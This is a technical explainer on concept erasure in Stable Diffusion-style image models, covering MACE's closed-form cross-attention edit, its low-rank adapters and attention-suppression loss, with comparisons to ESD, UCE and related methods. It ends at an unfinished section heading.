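# Hybrid concept erasure in diffusion models: a closed-form edit followed by low-rank fine-tuning

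## Erasing a concept from a text-to-image model

Concept erasure, which some papers call concept unlearning, changes a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer depicts a chosen person, object, artistic style or kind of content. These models are diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The person erasing the concept supplies a target phrase that names it, and the changed model draws something else when a prompt contains that phrase.

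Hybrid erasure removes a concept by first applying a weight change computed directly from a formula, then briefly training the model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the leading example, *MACE* (Mass Concept Erasure), and used it to remove as many as 100 concepts from one model.

### Why developers edit the weights

Image models train on pictures scraped from the web, including many that developers would prefer to leave out. Users can generate deepfakes of real people and passable imitations of a living illustrator's style. By 2023, artists had sued the makers of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by the model's developers, the training set also contains adult material, and no one should build a product on the model without extra safeguards.

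An easy safeguard is to filter the model's output, as the first Stable Diffusion did. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) pointed out that anyone running the model could switch the filter off, because the code and weights were both public. Filters therefore do little for models that people can download, though they do work when users can reach a model only through a company's servers.

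Retraining on cleaner data is thorough but takes a lot of computing time. According to its model card, the first Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours to train on A100 processors, or more than three weeks on the 256 processors listed. The results of retraining have also been disappointing. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images out of its training data. Gandikota and colleagues then ran 4,703 risky prompts through both versions, and a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop of slightly under half. Users also complained that ordinary pictures had got worse.

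Editing the finished model takes far less computation than retraining, and every copy of the edited weights includes the change. Commercial developers do something similar. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), from Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX image models, describes several rounds of targeted fine-tuning before release to suppress certain concepts, in addition to filtered training data and output filters. The company's reason is that nobody can recall every copy of an open model once a flaw is found. It reports that this fine-tuning cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier checkpoints, but it did not measure whether the protection survives further training by users.

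### From prompt to picture

Take the prompt "an airplane on a runway" and follow it through Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model on which most erasure research runs.

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table. The prompt occupies a fixed 77 slots, each holding a vector of 768 numbers (*Unsupervised Semantic Correspondence Using Stable Diffusion*, 2023). These vectors then pass through a text encoder. Stable Diffusion uses the one from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match captions with images. The encoder combines information from different tokens, so its output vector for "runway" also contains some information about the airplane. That vector would be slightly different if the prompt had been "a bicycle on a runway".

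That leak matters for erasure because a method that deals only with the word "airplane" leaves traces of the concept in the embeddings of the other words in the prompt. Those other words are called the surrounding words of the target phrase, and the traces are called residual information.

The picture, meanwhile, begins as random noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, had the idea of doing the work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. An autoencoder shrinks a 512 by 512 colour image to a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point, 48 times fewer numbers in all, and can expand it again afterwards. During training, the developers add a random amount of noise ε to the latent of a real image and ask a network to predict that noise, given the noisy latent z_t, the timestep t and the encoded caption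 c. The network minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where θ stands for its weights. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, and repeats. Lu and colleagues use 50 such steps. The decoder then turns the final latent into an image.

At each step the sampler usually makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

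ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t) + α [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t)], with α greater than 1

This is classifier-free guidance, which pushes the image more strongly towards the prompt than the plain prediction would. A common setting for α is 7.5.

The prompt gets into the network through its cross-attention layers. The network is a U-Net, which processes the latent at several resolutions, from 64 by 64 down to 8 by 8 and back up. Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *P+*, count 16 cross-attention layers along the way. In each of them, two weight matrices act on every word embedding e. The key projection W_k produces a key, k = W_k e, and the value projection W_v produces a value, v = W_v e. A third matrix turns the image features at each location into a query q. The layer compares every query with every key:

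A = softmax(q kᵀ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with d. The softmax turns the scores at each location into positive weights that add up to 1 across the 77 tokens. The weights for one token at all locations form that token's attention map, which shows roughly where the word acts on the image. For "airplane", the map should be bright where the fuselage is forming. The layer's output is A v, which at each location is an average of the tokens' values, weighted by attention.

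The two ways to weaken a word are therefore to change its value, which is what the word contributes, or to change its key, which determines where in the image it contributes and how strongly.

Different cross-attention layers control different aspects of the image. Voynov and colleagues gave the prompt "green lizard" to the low-resolution layers and "red cube" to the high-resolution layers, and the model drew a red lizard. The low-resolution layers had determined the object and the high-resolution layers its colour. An edit meant to remove both the shape and the look of something probably has to reach all 16 cross-attention layers.

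Even so, the targeted key and value projections in all 16 layers total only about 19 million weights, a little over 2 per cent of the 860 million that CompVis gives for the U-Net. That total is based on the layer widths listed in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), which are 320, 640 or 1,280 features. In a 320-wide layer, for example, each key or value projection is a 320 by 768 matrix.

### Low-rank adaptation

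Even 19 million weights are more than a small change needs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way to train far fewer, originally for large language models. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA

If W has 320 rows and 768 columns, then B is 320 by r and A is r by 768, where r is a small number called the rank. W has 245,760 weights. At rank 4, B and A together have 4 × (320 + 768) = 4,352, under 2 per cent as many. At rank 1, which Lu and colleagues use in every MACE experiment, they have 1,088.

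The saving limits what the update can do. A rank-1 update can respond to only one direction in the space of word embeddings and can shift the output along only one direction. Hu and colleagues expected that such limited updates would often be enough, because the weight changes needed to adapt a large model to a new task tend to have a simple structure. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, the developer can add BA into W and release a single matrix. The merged model runs at the same speed as before and has no separate part that a user could remove.

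Hobbyists and companies also use LoRA to teach open models new faces and styles, so a model that had a concept erased with LoRA may well be fine-tuned with it again.

### What counts as a good erasure

Lu and colleagues set three criteria, and most papers use some version of them. Efficacy means that the concept does not appear when the prompt names it. The image should still look natural and ideally show a broader category that the concept belongs to, such as another person in place of a celebrity. Generality means that the concept also does not appear when the prompt uses a synonym. Specificity means that prompts about anything else produce much the same images as before.

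Their test on everyday objects shows how this works in practice. They erase "airplane", generate 200 images from the prompt "a photo of the airplane", and let CLIP classify them; the fewer it recognises as airplanes, the better the efficacy. They do the same with "aircraft", "plane" and "jet" for generality, and with nine untouched classes, such as "bird" and "truck", for specificity. One number then combines the three accuracies:

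H = 3 / [1/(1 − Acc_e) + 1/Acc_s + 1/(1 − Acc_g)]

Acc_e is the accuracy on the erased object, Acc_s on the other objects and Acc_g on the synonyms. The score is a harmonic mean, so failure on any one count lowers it sharply. The unedited model draws the other nine classes almost perfectly but would score only about 6 per cent, because it also draws airplanes on request.

The criteria conflict. A model that returned grey static for every prompt would have perfect efficacy and generality but no specificity. Specificity is hardest to preserve for concepts close to the erased one. When Lu and colleagues erase Bill Clinton, for example, they also check that the model can still draw Bill Murray.

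None of the three criteria covers what happens after a model is released. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call for a further criterion, persistence, because users often fine-tune the models they download, and this can bring back an erased concept.

### Three families of method

The oldest family relies on gradient fine-tuning, meaning that it adjusts the weights over many small training steps. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), by Gandikota and colleagues, is the standard example, and it needs only the name of the concept, no pictures. Two copies of the model run side by side, one frozen and one in training. The copy in training produces a half-finished image from the concept's name. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once without. The difference between its two predictions is the direction in which the name pulls the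 picture, and the training teaches the other copy to go the opposite way:

ε_new(z_t, c, t) ← ε_frozen(z_t, t) − η [ε_frozen(z_t, c, t) − ε_frozen(z_t, t)]

where c is now the concept's name and η sets the strength of the push. This is classifier-free guidance with the sign flipped, and after 1,000 steps the reversal is part of the weights.

The results depend heavily on which weights are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names Van Gogh and leaves other painters nearly untouched. ESD-u trains everything except cross-attention, and it also removes some of Van Gogh from other artists' styles. This wider effect is unwanted when erasing a painter's style, but Gandikota and colleagues wanted it for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

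Closed-form editing requires no training. The developer decides what the key and value projections should output for certain words, then calculates in one step the matrix that comes closest to producing those outputs. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) is the best-known method of this kind. The replacement outputs usually come from a mapping concept, a neutral stand-in such as "a person" for a celebrity or "sky" for an automobile.

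Hybrid methods combine a closed-form edit with fine-tuning. In MACE, the edit first stops the surrounding words from evoking the target concept, as "runway" can evoke an airplane. LoRA training then suppresses attention to the target phrase itself, with a separate adapter for each concept. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, instead classify MACE as closed-form editing, and their third category covers methods that intervene during generation without changing the weights. That classification leaves out half of the method, the training of the adapters by gradient descent, which takes 50 steps in most experiments and 120 for explicit content.

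### An old model as the test bed

Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that is small by current standards. FLUX.2 [dev], described in Black Forest Labs' 2026 statement, has 32 billion parameters, about 37 times as many as the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4. *VisualErase* (2026), published in October, still tests on version 1.4, and *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that this is the model used most often in erasure studies.

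This is partly habit, since a new method needs the same base model as its rivals for a fair comparison. Version 1.4 also runs on a single consumer graphics card and readily generates the content that people want to erase. Lu and colleagues easily found 200 celebrities whose generated portraits were correctly identified by a face detector more than 99 per cent of the time.

The other reason is that ESD, UCE and MACE were designed to change cross-attention layers, and Flux has no separate cross-attention layers because text and image share one joint attention. *EraseAnything++* (2026) examines this problem in detail. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) offers one way around it, which is to edit only the CLIP text encoder, a component Flux also contains.

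Specificity scores from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may overstate how well erasure methods preserve neighbouring concepts in newer models. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), ESD erased "dog" about equally well from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the larger SDXL and FLUX, with scores of 75, 77 and 78 per cent. But its score for preserving neighbouring concepts fell from 93.5 per cent on version 1.4 to 77.1 on SDXL and 35.6 on FLUX. This is only one method and one concept, but the drop is large enough to cast doubt on other specificity scores from version 1.4 as a guide to newer models.

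## The closed-form edit to how surrounding words are read

MACE begins with residual information. Lu and colleagues showed that these traces in the surrounding words can be enough to produce the concept.

### The puppy test

Lu and colleagues encoded a prompt about a puppy, then replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the last end-of-text token, the marker that closes every prompt. The image network still drew a puppy, even though it no longer received the embedding for that word. When they repeated the swap with other concepts, the attention maps of the remaining words still followed the outline of the object whose word had been replaced. They give examples but no success rate, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

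How much of the concept a word picks up depends on its position in the prompt. In CLIP's text encoder, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so information accumulates towards the end of the prompt, as *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) illustrates with maps of the encoder's attention. In "a photo of the airplane on a runway", replacing "airplane" with "bicycle" would leave the embeddings of "a photo of the" unchanged but alter those of "on a runway".

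According to *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024), the end-of-text token fills every unused slot after the prompt, so about seventy of them follow a short prompt like "a photo of the airplane". When Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) set the end-of-text token's attention map to zero in *TRCE*, the content of the image changed dramatically.

This complicates the puppy test, because the token that Lu and colleagues put in place of "puppy" was itself an end-of-text token, which already contained information about the puppy. The test shows that the rest of the encoded prompt is enough to produce the concept, but not that an ordinary word such as "runway" could do so without the end-of-text tokens.

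In some newer models, the traces spread further. FLUX uses the T5 text encoder, in which every token draws on every other, so even the words before the concept carry traces of it. *Uni-AdaVD* reports that neither masking the content words nor masking the end-of-text tokens reliably removed a concept from FLUX.

### What the edit changes

The first step of MACE changes the key projection W_k and the value projection W_v, the two matrices that read the text encoder's word vectors. It doesn't change the text encoder, so the vector for "runway" is the same before and after the edit, including its traces of "airplane". Lu and colleagues describe this step as discouraging the model from embedding residual information into other words, and people sometimes call it an embedding edit, but both descriptions are inaccurate if taken literally.

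*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) changes the embeddings themselves by fine-tuning the text encoder while keeping the image network frozen. It pairs each prompt that contains the concept with a near-identical prompt that does not, and trains the encoder until a second network can no longer distinguish the two sets of embeddings. This training applies to every word of the prompt, not just the words that name the concept.

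MACE also uses pairs of prompts, one containing the target phrase and the other with the mapping concept in its place. If the mapping concept is "sky", "a photo of the airplane on a runway" becomes "a photo of the sky on a runway". The second prompt gives an embedding for "runway" computed without "airplane" in the text. To get enough surrounding words, Lu and colleagues use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write a range of prompts around each target phrase.

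Write e_i for the embedding of a surrounding word in the airplane prompt and g_i for the embedding of the same word in the sky prompt. Write p_j for the embeddings of words that should keep their present reading. W is the original key projection and W′ the new one. MACE picks the W′ that minimises

Σ_i ‖W′e_i − W g_i‖² + λ Σ_j ‖W′p_j − W p_j‖²

The first sum is small when "runway" in the airplane prompt gets the key it had in the sky prompt before the edit. The second sum is small when the preserved words keep their old keys, and λ sets its weight. A separate calculation edits the values in the same way, with W_v in place of W_k.

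The method treats a weight matrix as a kind of memory in which each embedding retrieves a stored key. The edit rewrites the entries for the surrounding words and is designed to preserve the others.

### Solving for the new matrix

The expression is a sum of squares, so its minimum lies where the derivative with respect to W′ is zero:

2 Σ_i (W′e_i − W g_i) e_iᵀ + 2λ Σ_j (W′p_j − W p_j) p_jᵀ = 0

Dividing by 2 and collecting the terms with W′ on the left gives

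W′ (Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ + λ Σ_j p_j p_jᵀ) = Σ_i W g_i e_iᵀ + λ Σ_j W p_j p_jᵀ

Call the matrix in brackets M. If M has an inverse, the answer is

W′ = (Σ_i W g_i e_iᵀ + λ Σ_j W p_j p_jᵀ) M⁻¹

That is the whole first stage.

Subtracting the old matrix from both sides makes the formula easier to interpret:

W′ − W = W [Σ_i (g_i − e_i) e_iᵀ] M⁻¹

The change depends on the gaps g_i − e_i, which are the traces. In CLIP, a word before the target phrase has the same embedding in both prompts, so its gap is zero and it adds nothing to the change. It still appears in M, where it acts as one more word to preserve.

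W is also the leftmost factor, and none of the factors to its right depend on which layer is being edited. The edit therefore has the same effect as multiplying every embedding by one fixed 768 by 768 matrix before cross-attention, and M has to be inverted only once for the keys and values of all 16 layers. The edit also acts on every word of every prompt, whether or not the prompt mentions an airplane. How much a word's reading changes depends only on its embedding.

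The remaining question is when M has an inverse. For any non-zero vector x,

xᵀMx = Σ_i (xᵀe_i)² + λ Σ_j (xᵀp_j)²

This is never negative, and it is zero only if x is at right angles to every embedding in both sums. So M is invertible exactly when the embeddings together span all 768 dimensions. Each embedding adds at most one dimension, so the formula needs at least 768 of them, and a few dozen words about runways would not be enough. Lu and colleagues rely on the preserved words, which are so numerous that their embeddings very likely span all the dimensions.

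UCE, the closed-form method that MACE builds on, adds each of the 768 coordinate axes to the list of things to preserve (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, 2023). This guarantees that an inverse exists, however short the rest of the list is. *Empty SPACE* (2026) writes this safeguard as a third term in UCE's objective and notes that it also helps to preserve other concepts.

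### What the preservation term protects

The preserved words come from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. The solution uses these words' embeddings only through the sums Σ p_j p_jᵀ and Σ W p_j p_jᵀ, so Lu and colleagues compute those sums once and store them. The first is a 768 by 768 matrix regardless of the number of captions, and they can reuse it for every later erasure.

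The stored sums protect some directions much better than others, because the penalty for changing how the model reads a direction grows with the number of captions that use it. MS-COCO captions describe everyday scenes and seldom name film stars or painters, so they give little protection to the celebrities and artists a developer wants to keep.

For those tasks, Lu and colleagues add another preservation sum over the people to be retained, with its own weight. That weight is 0.8 when they erase one celebrity and 20 when they erase a hundred, while the weight on the MS-COCO sum stays at 0.0001. The two weights are not directly comparable because the MS-COCO sum has far more terms. For explicit content, they use only the MS-COCO sum.

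MS-COCO captions often mention everyday objects such as cats, dogs and airplanes, so preserving these captions would protect the objects that the developer wants to erase. When erasing such objects, Lu and colleagues therefore replace the second sum with ‖W′ − W‖², which penalises all changes to the matrix equally. The best weight on this penalty seems to vary greatly between objects, as they use 0.1 for "truck", 10 for "dog" and 1,000 for "airplane". Anyone erasing a new object would probably have to search for a suitable value.

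### A two-dimensional example

The trade-off between editing and preserving is easier to see if each word's embedding has two numbers instead of 768. Suppose the first number measures how strongly a word relates to runways and the second how strongly it relates to airplanes. Let W be the identity matrix, so that each word's key starts out equal to its embedding.

In the airplane prompt, "runway" has the embedding (1, 1), and the edit should make the model read it as (1, 0). The edit should not change how the model reads a plain "runway", at (1, 0), or a harmless word such as "wing", at (0, 1).

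With λ = 1, the formula gives

M = [2 1; 1 2], and W′ = [2 1; 0 1] M⁻¹ = [1 0; −1/3 2/3]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying W′ by each embedding gives the new readings. The same calculation with other weights fills in the rest of the table.

| Preservation weight λ | "runway" with traces, (1, 1), should become (1, 0) | Plain "runway", should stay (1, 0) | "wing", should stay (0, 1) |
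|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1, 0.83) | (1, −0.08) | (0, 0.92) |
| 1 | (1, 0.33) | (1, −0.33) | (0, 0.67) |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.05) | (1, −0.48) | (0, 0.52) |

The edit has little effect at weight 10, where "wing" keeps 92 per cent of its strength and "runway" keeps 83 per cent of its airplane trace. At weight 1, a third of the trace remains and "wing" has lost a third of its strength. At weight 0.1, the trace is nearly gone, but "wing" keeps only about half its strength. The edit also changes the plain "runway", which needed no correction, and leaves it with a negative airplane trace.

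No weight produces the intended output for all three words, because the edited embedding is the sum of the two preserved ones, (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1), and a matrix maps a sum of vectors to the sum of their outputs. Any matrix that leaves the outputs for both preserved words unchanged must therefore also leave the airplane trace unchanged.

The argument for inverting M relies on the MS-COCO words to span all 768 dimensions of the embedding space. If they do, every direction is used by some preserved word, and only the original matrix preserves all of the words perfectly. At best, the edit can push the damage into directions that few captions use.

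### Choosing the mapping concept

For most tasks, Lu and colleagues use a broader category. "Melania Trump" becomes "a woman" when they erase only her, and groups of celebrities become "a person". Artists' names become "art", and the words for explicit content become "a person wearing clothes".

They found no suitable broader category for the ten object classes, so they replaced each class with a type of scenery chosen at random from sky, ground, street and forest. For example, automobile became sky, ship became ground and bird became street.

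Random scenery may not be the best replacement. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares seven replacements for the same erased concept and measures how much each one disturbs other concepts. A synonym disturbed them least, but it is useless for erasure because replacing "airplane" with "aircraft" still produces airplanes. Among the other replacements, a closely related concept from the same class preserved the rest of the model best in all five groups of concepts. Unrelated concepts performed about the same as an empty prompt. With every replacement, the damage was mostly limited to concepts close to the erased one, although erasing almost any concept affected "bell cote" and "oboe".

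By that result, "bus" should be a safer substitute for "automobile" than "sky" is. But in MACE's first stage, a near neighbour like "bus" would leave the surrounding words with traces of a bus, which resemble traces of a car. A distant concept like "sky" removes more of what the words "on the motorway" suggest about vehicles. Neither study tests this directly.

### How UCE uses the same formula

UCE came out before MACE and minimises almost the same expression:

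Σ_i ‖W′c_i − W c_i*‖² + Σ_j ‖W′c_j − W c_j‖²

UCE and MACE's first stage differ in which words go into the first sum. In UCE, c_i is the embedding of the target phrase and c_i* is the embedding of its replacement. For example, Gandikota and colleagues map the name of the artist Kelly McKernan to "art". For nudity, the replacement is an empty prompt. To erase airplanes, UCE changes how the model reads "airplane", whereas MACE's first stage changes how it reads surrounding words such as "runway".

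When a name has several tokens, UCE matches its last token to the last token of the replacement. This makes sense with CLIP, whose text encoder computes each token's embedding from that token and the ones before it. In "Van Gogh", only the embedding of "Gogh" can therefore reflect the whole name.

Both methods descend from TIME, which changed what a model generates by default. For example, TIME could make roses blue by mapping the words of "a pack of roses" to the corresponding words of "a pack of blue roses". Its only safeguard was a penalty on all changes to the matrix, which MACE also falls back on for objects. Gandikota and colleagues point out that such a general penalty risks side effects on related concepts, since editing doctors to be female might also affect teachers. UCE therefore has an explicit list of concepts to preserve. The same formula, rearranged to give the change in the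 weights, underlies MEMIT, a method for editing facts in language models.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes MACE as an extension of UCE that trains an adapter for each concept and merges the adapters with a closed-form step. This description is accurate about the shared mathematics but omits the edit to the surrounding words, which is MACE's largest departure from UCE. The paper also notes that UCE has the practical advantage of working in any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, while MACE's adapter training ties it to diffusion models.

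UCE has its own difficulty because mixing also affects the embedding of the concept's name. According to *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, the embedding of "Church" in "An image of Church" carries weak information from the preceding words. The name therefore has a slightly different embedding in every prompt, and an edit calculated from one version fits the others only approximately. The effect is small, but it helps explain why even edits designed to leave other concepts unchanged still disturb them a little.

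Chen and colleagues apply the formula only to the reading of the end-of-text token, not to the target phrase or the ordinary words around it. They map the token's reading in a prompt with the unwanted concept to its reading in the same kind of prompt with a safe one. The token summarises the whole prompt, so the edit can also catch a concept that the prompt implies without naming it. Their calculation changes only the first end-of-text token of each prompt, because the others carry similar information. They avoid the start-of-text token because it strongly influences the composition of the image.

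### Why MACE leaves the target's own key out

Lu and colleagues leave the target phrase out of the mapping to protect other concepts connected with it. For example, "Bill Clinton" shares a word with "Bill Murray", so moving the key for "Bill" towards "a person" would also move every other Bill partly in that direction. Chen and colleagues similarly object to editing keywords, because a keyword's embedding mostly represents the concept itself and contains little of the surrounding prompt, and because remapping many keywords makes a model forget quickly.

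The target's key stays only approximately the same, although Lu and colleagues write that it is unchanged. The new matrix applies to the target phrase as well as to every other word, and the formula does nothing to preserve the target's key unless the target is among the preserved words. In the two-dimensional example, "wing" lost up to half its strength without being part of the edit, and even the preservation term did not prevent this. The embedding of "airplane" is likely to overlap with the airplane traces in "runway", so its key will also change, by an amount that depends on the overlap.

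The first stage erases concepts only weakly on its own. Lu and colleagues tested it on 100 celebrities. A face detector recognised 96 per cent of the original model's portraits of them, and 68 per cent after the edit. Recognition of 100 other celebrities, whom the edit was supposed to preserve, fell from 94 to 85 per cent. A stronger edit would presumably have erased more of the first group and damaged more of the second, as in the two-dimensional example.

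It is unclear what causes the drop from 96 to 68 per cent. Three of the five test prompts, such as "a portrait of" followed by the name, end with the celebrity's name, so only the end-of-text tokens after it can carry traces of it. The improvement on those prompts must come from changing how the end-of-text tokens or the name itself are read. Lu and colleagues do not report results for each prompt. Comparing these three with the other two, in which words like "at a public event" follow the name, would show how much the ordinary surrounding words contribute.

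After the closed-form edit, most of the portraits are still recognisable because the celebrity's name is still in the prompt and the model still attends to it. MACE trains low-rank adapters on top of the edited matrices to deal with the name itself.

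## The low-rank adapters that suppress attention to the concept

For each concept, MACE's second stage trains one LoRA adapter. A closed-form step then merges all the adapters into one set of weights.

Each adapter consists of 32 small updates, one for the key projection and one for the value projection in each of the 16 cross-attention layers. At rank 1, these updates total about 50,000 weights per concept.

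### Eight images and a mask

Lu and colleagues use the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate eight training images per concept, or 800 images for a hundred celebrities. Grounded-SAM, which finds an object from a written description and traces its outline, then produces a mask M for each image. The mask is 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere.

At each training step, the program adds noise to an image, up to the level of some timestep t, and passes it through the image network with a prompt such as "photo of airplane". This network already contains the closed-form edit, so the adapters only have to suppress what remains of the concept. Training uses only the attention maps from the cross-attention layers and ignores the network's noise prediction.

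Write A_il for the attention map of token i in layer l, and S for the set of tokens in the target phrase. The loss is

Σ_{i∈S} Σ_l ‖A_il ⊙ M‖²

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the map by the mask at each location, and the squared norm adds up the squares of the results. Because the mask is zero outside the object's outline, the loss is the total squared attention that the target phrase receives inside the outline.

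Suppressing attention to a concept reverses a method for making missing objects appear. Stable Diffusion sometimes draws only one of the two animals in a prompt like "a horse and a dog". *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by adjusting the partly denoised image until at least one part of it attends strongly to each animal's word. If a subject needs strong attention somewhere in the image to appear, weakening attention to its word everywhere should remove it.

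*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already used squared attention as an erasure loss, with as few as 35 training steps, or about 30 seconds. It uses no mask, draws timesteps uniformly from the whole range and fine-tunes the U-Net itself, without a closed-form edit beforehand.

Lu and colleagues warn in the instructions published with their code that imprecise or missing masks may worsen results, but neither of their ablation tables includes a run without masks, so it is unclear how much the masks matter.

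### What the loss rewards

Squaring the attention focuses the training on the places where the name has the most influence. If the name receives 30 per cent of the attention at one location and 3 per cent at another, the same small decrease in its score reduces the loss about 70 times as much at the first. The gradient shrinks as the attention falls, and a softmax weight can never reach exactly zero, so the training weakens the model's attention to the name without eliminating it.

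The published formula also weights the layers unequally. A 64 by 64 map has 64 times as many locations as an 8 by 8 map, so an equally bright airplane adds about 64 times as much to the loss in the larger map. The loss therefore gives the most weight to the high-resolution layers, which determined only the colour in the experiment with the red lizard.

Attention is an imperfect measure of a word's influence. Chefer and colleagues found that when the model leaves out a subject, the map for its word can still show high attention in irrelevant parts of the picture, and that a single location with high attention may yield only a silhouette. *Attend-and-Excite* and MACE both work on Stable Diffusion's U-Net, where the link between attention and content is strong enough to be useful. The link may be weaker in the transformers that have since replaced the U-Net. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*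 (2026) reports that the amount of attention a token receives in these models does not reliably predict whether the token is needed for the image to match the prompt.

### Where the attention goes instead

The softmax weights at each location add up to 1, so any attention the name loses has to go to other tokens. Suppose that at one location the start-of-text token gets 50 per cent of the attention, the name 30, the end-of-text tokens 15 and the other words 5. If an adapter lowers the name's score by 3 and leaves the other scores alone, the name's share falls to 2 per cent. The other shares rise in proportion, to 70, 21 and 7 per cent.

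Much of the attention taken from the concept probably goes to the start-of-text token. Chefer and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion consistently gives this token so much attention that they had to exclude it before comparing attention to the words in the prompt. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) found that with ordinary prompts, attention gradually concentrates on this token during denoising. *ADAPT* (2026) reports that the token also gets high attention scores throughout generation in the newer Stable Diffusion 3.

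Attention to the start-of-text token does not interfere with erasure. No token precedes it, so CLIP gives it the same embedding in every prompt, and that embedding cannot contain information about whether the prompt mentions an airplane or a celebrity.

The end-of-text tokens, however, come after the name and contain traces of it. They also receive a good deal of attention. *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) describes them and the padding in unused slots as an attention sink. In its measurements on SDXL, the prompt's own tokens held 77 to 80 per cent of the attention, which leaves about a fifth for the marker and padding tokens.

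In the example above, suppressing the name raised the end-of-text tokens' share of attention from 15 to 21 per cent. If those tokens still carried the concept at full strength, the adapter would strengthen one source of the concept while weakening another. This is another reason to edit the surrounding words before training the adapters.

### How the loss reaches the values

The loss contains only attention maps, which depend on queries and keys, so it is not obvious how this loss can train the value projection W_v.

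Each layer adds its output A v to the image features, and later layers compute their queries from those features. A change to the values in layer 3 therefore changes the queries and attention maps in layers 4 to 16. During training, the gradient flows back along the same path.

The amount of this signal a value adapter gets depends on its position. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) numbers the cross-attention layers from 1 to 16, with layers 1 to 6 in the downsampling path, layer 7 in the middle and layers 8 to 16 in the upsampling path. The value adapter in layer 1 can lower the loss in 15 later layers, while the one in layer 15 can lower it only in layer 16. The value adapter in layer 16 has no later cross-attention layer to influence, so it receives no gradient. If it starts with no effect, as LoRA adapters normally do, it still has none when training ends.

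The loss therefore trains the value adapters to change the developing image in any way that makes later layers attend less to the word "airplane". It doesn't directly train them to remove the airplane from what the word contributes to the picture. Removing it is one way to lower the loss, but a change that distorts images more generally could also work.

### Sparing the early denoising steps

Stable Diffusion generates an image by removing noise, counting down from timestep 1,000 (pure noise) to timestep 0 (almost clean). Portraits of Bill Clinton and Bill Murray look much alike at first, when each is a vague outline that could become anyone's face, and they become recognizable as particular people only later. Lu and colleagues call the turning point spontaneous symmetry breaking, a term from physics. They argue that training an adapter on timesteps before this point in generation would affect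 everyone called Bill or Clinton, while training on timesteps after it can target a single person.

They therefore draw the training timestep from a distribution that favours the later part of generation, where t is small. Its density is

ξ(t) = [σ(0.05(t − 200)) − σ(0.05(t − 400))] / Z

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and Z scales the whole so that the probabilities add up to 1. The first term rises around t = 200 and the second cancels it around t = 400, which leaves a plateau with soft edges. About 86 per cent of the draws fall between 200 and 400, and fewer than one in a thousand above 500.

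A 50-step sampler has completed about 30 steps when it reaches t = 400, and the layout is settled by then. Chefer and colleagues stop adjusting the image after step 25 of 50 because the final steps no longer move objects.

The adapters remain active in the early steps, though. Their weights are the same at every timestep, and so are the keys they produce, because the prompt embeddings do not depend on t. The sampling only determines which attention maps training is meant to suppress, so it is unclear why it should protect Bill Murray.

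The algebra of a rank-1 adapter suggests an answer. Write the update to the key projection as b aᵀ, where b and a are single vectors. It adds b(aᵀe) to the key of a word with embedding e. At a location with query q, the word's score then changes by

(qᵀb)(aᵀe) / √d

The factor aᵀe depends only on the word, and qᵀb depends only on the image at that location. The word "Bill" has the same embedding in "a portrait of Bill Clinton" and "a portrait of Bill Murray", because CLIP computes it without using the words that follow. So aᵀe for "Bill" is identical in both prompts, and only qᵀb can differ.

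Early in generation, the two half-formed faces give nearly the same queries, so training there would find a vector b that responds to almost any face. Later, the queries contain details of Clinton's face, so training can find a b that responds more to those details than to Murray's. The surnames also help distinguish the men, since "Clinton" and "Murray" have different embeddings. This follows from the formula and from how CLIP works, but Lu and colleagues do not measure the queries.

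The paper reports that the method works best when many erased concepts share words with concepts worth keeping. It calls the improvement incremental when few concepts are erased or the names do not overlap.

Some concepts begin to shape an image well before denoising reaches the training window. *Dominant vs. Dominated* studied prompts in which one concept crowds out another. In 253 of 300 such prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave the dominant concept's word the most attention in the low-resolution layers at the first denoising step. To suppress such a concept, an adapter trained at t = 300 has to work equally well on the very different queries near t = 1,000, and its training doesn't ensure that it will.

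### Training keys, values or both

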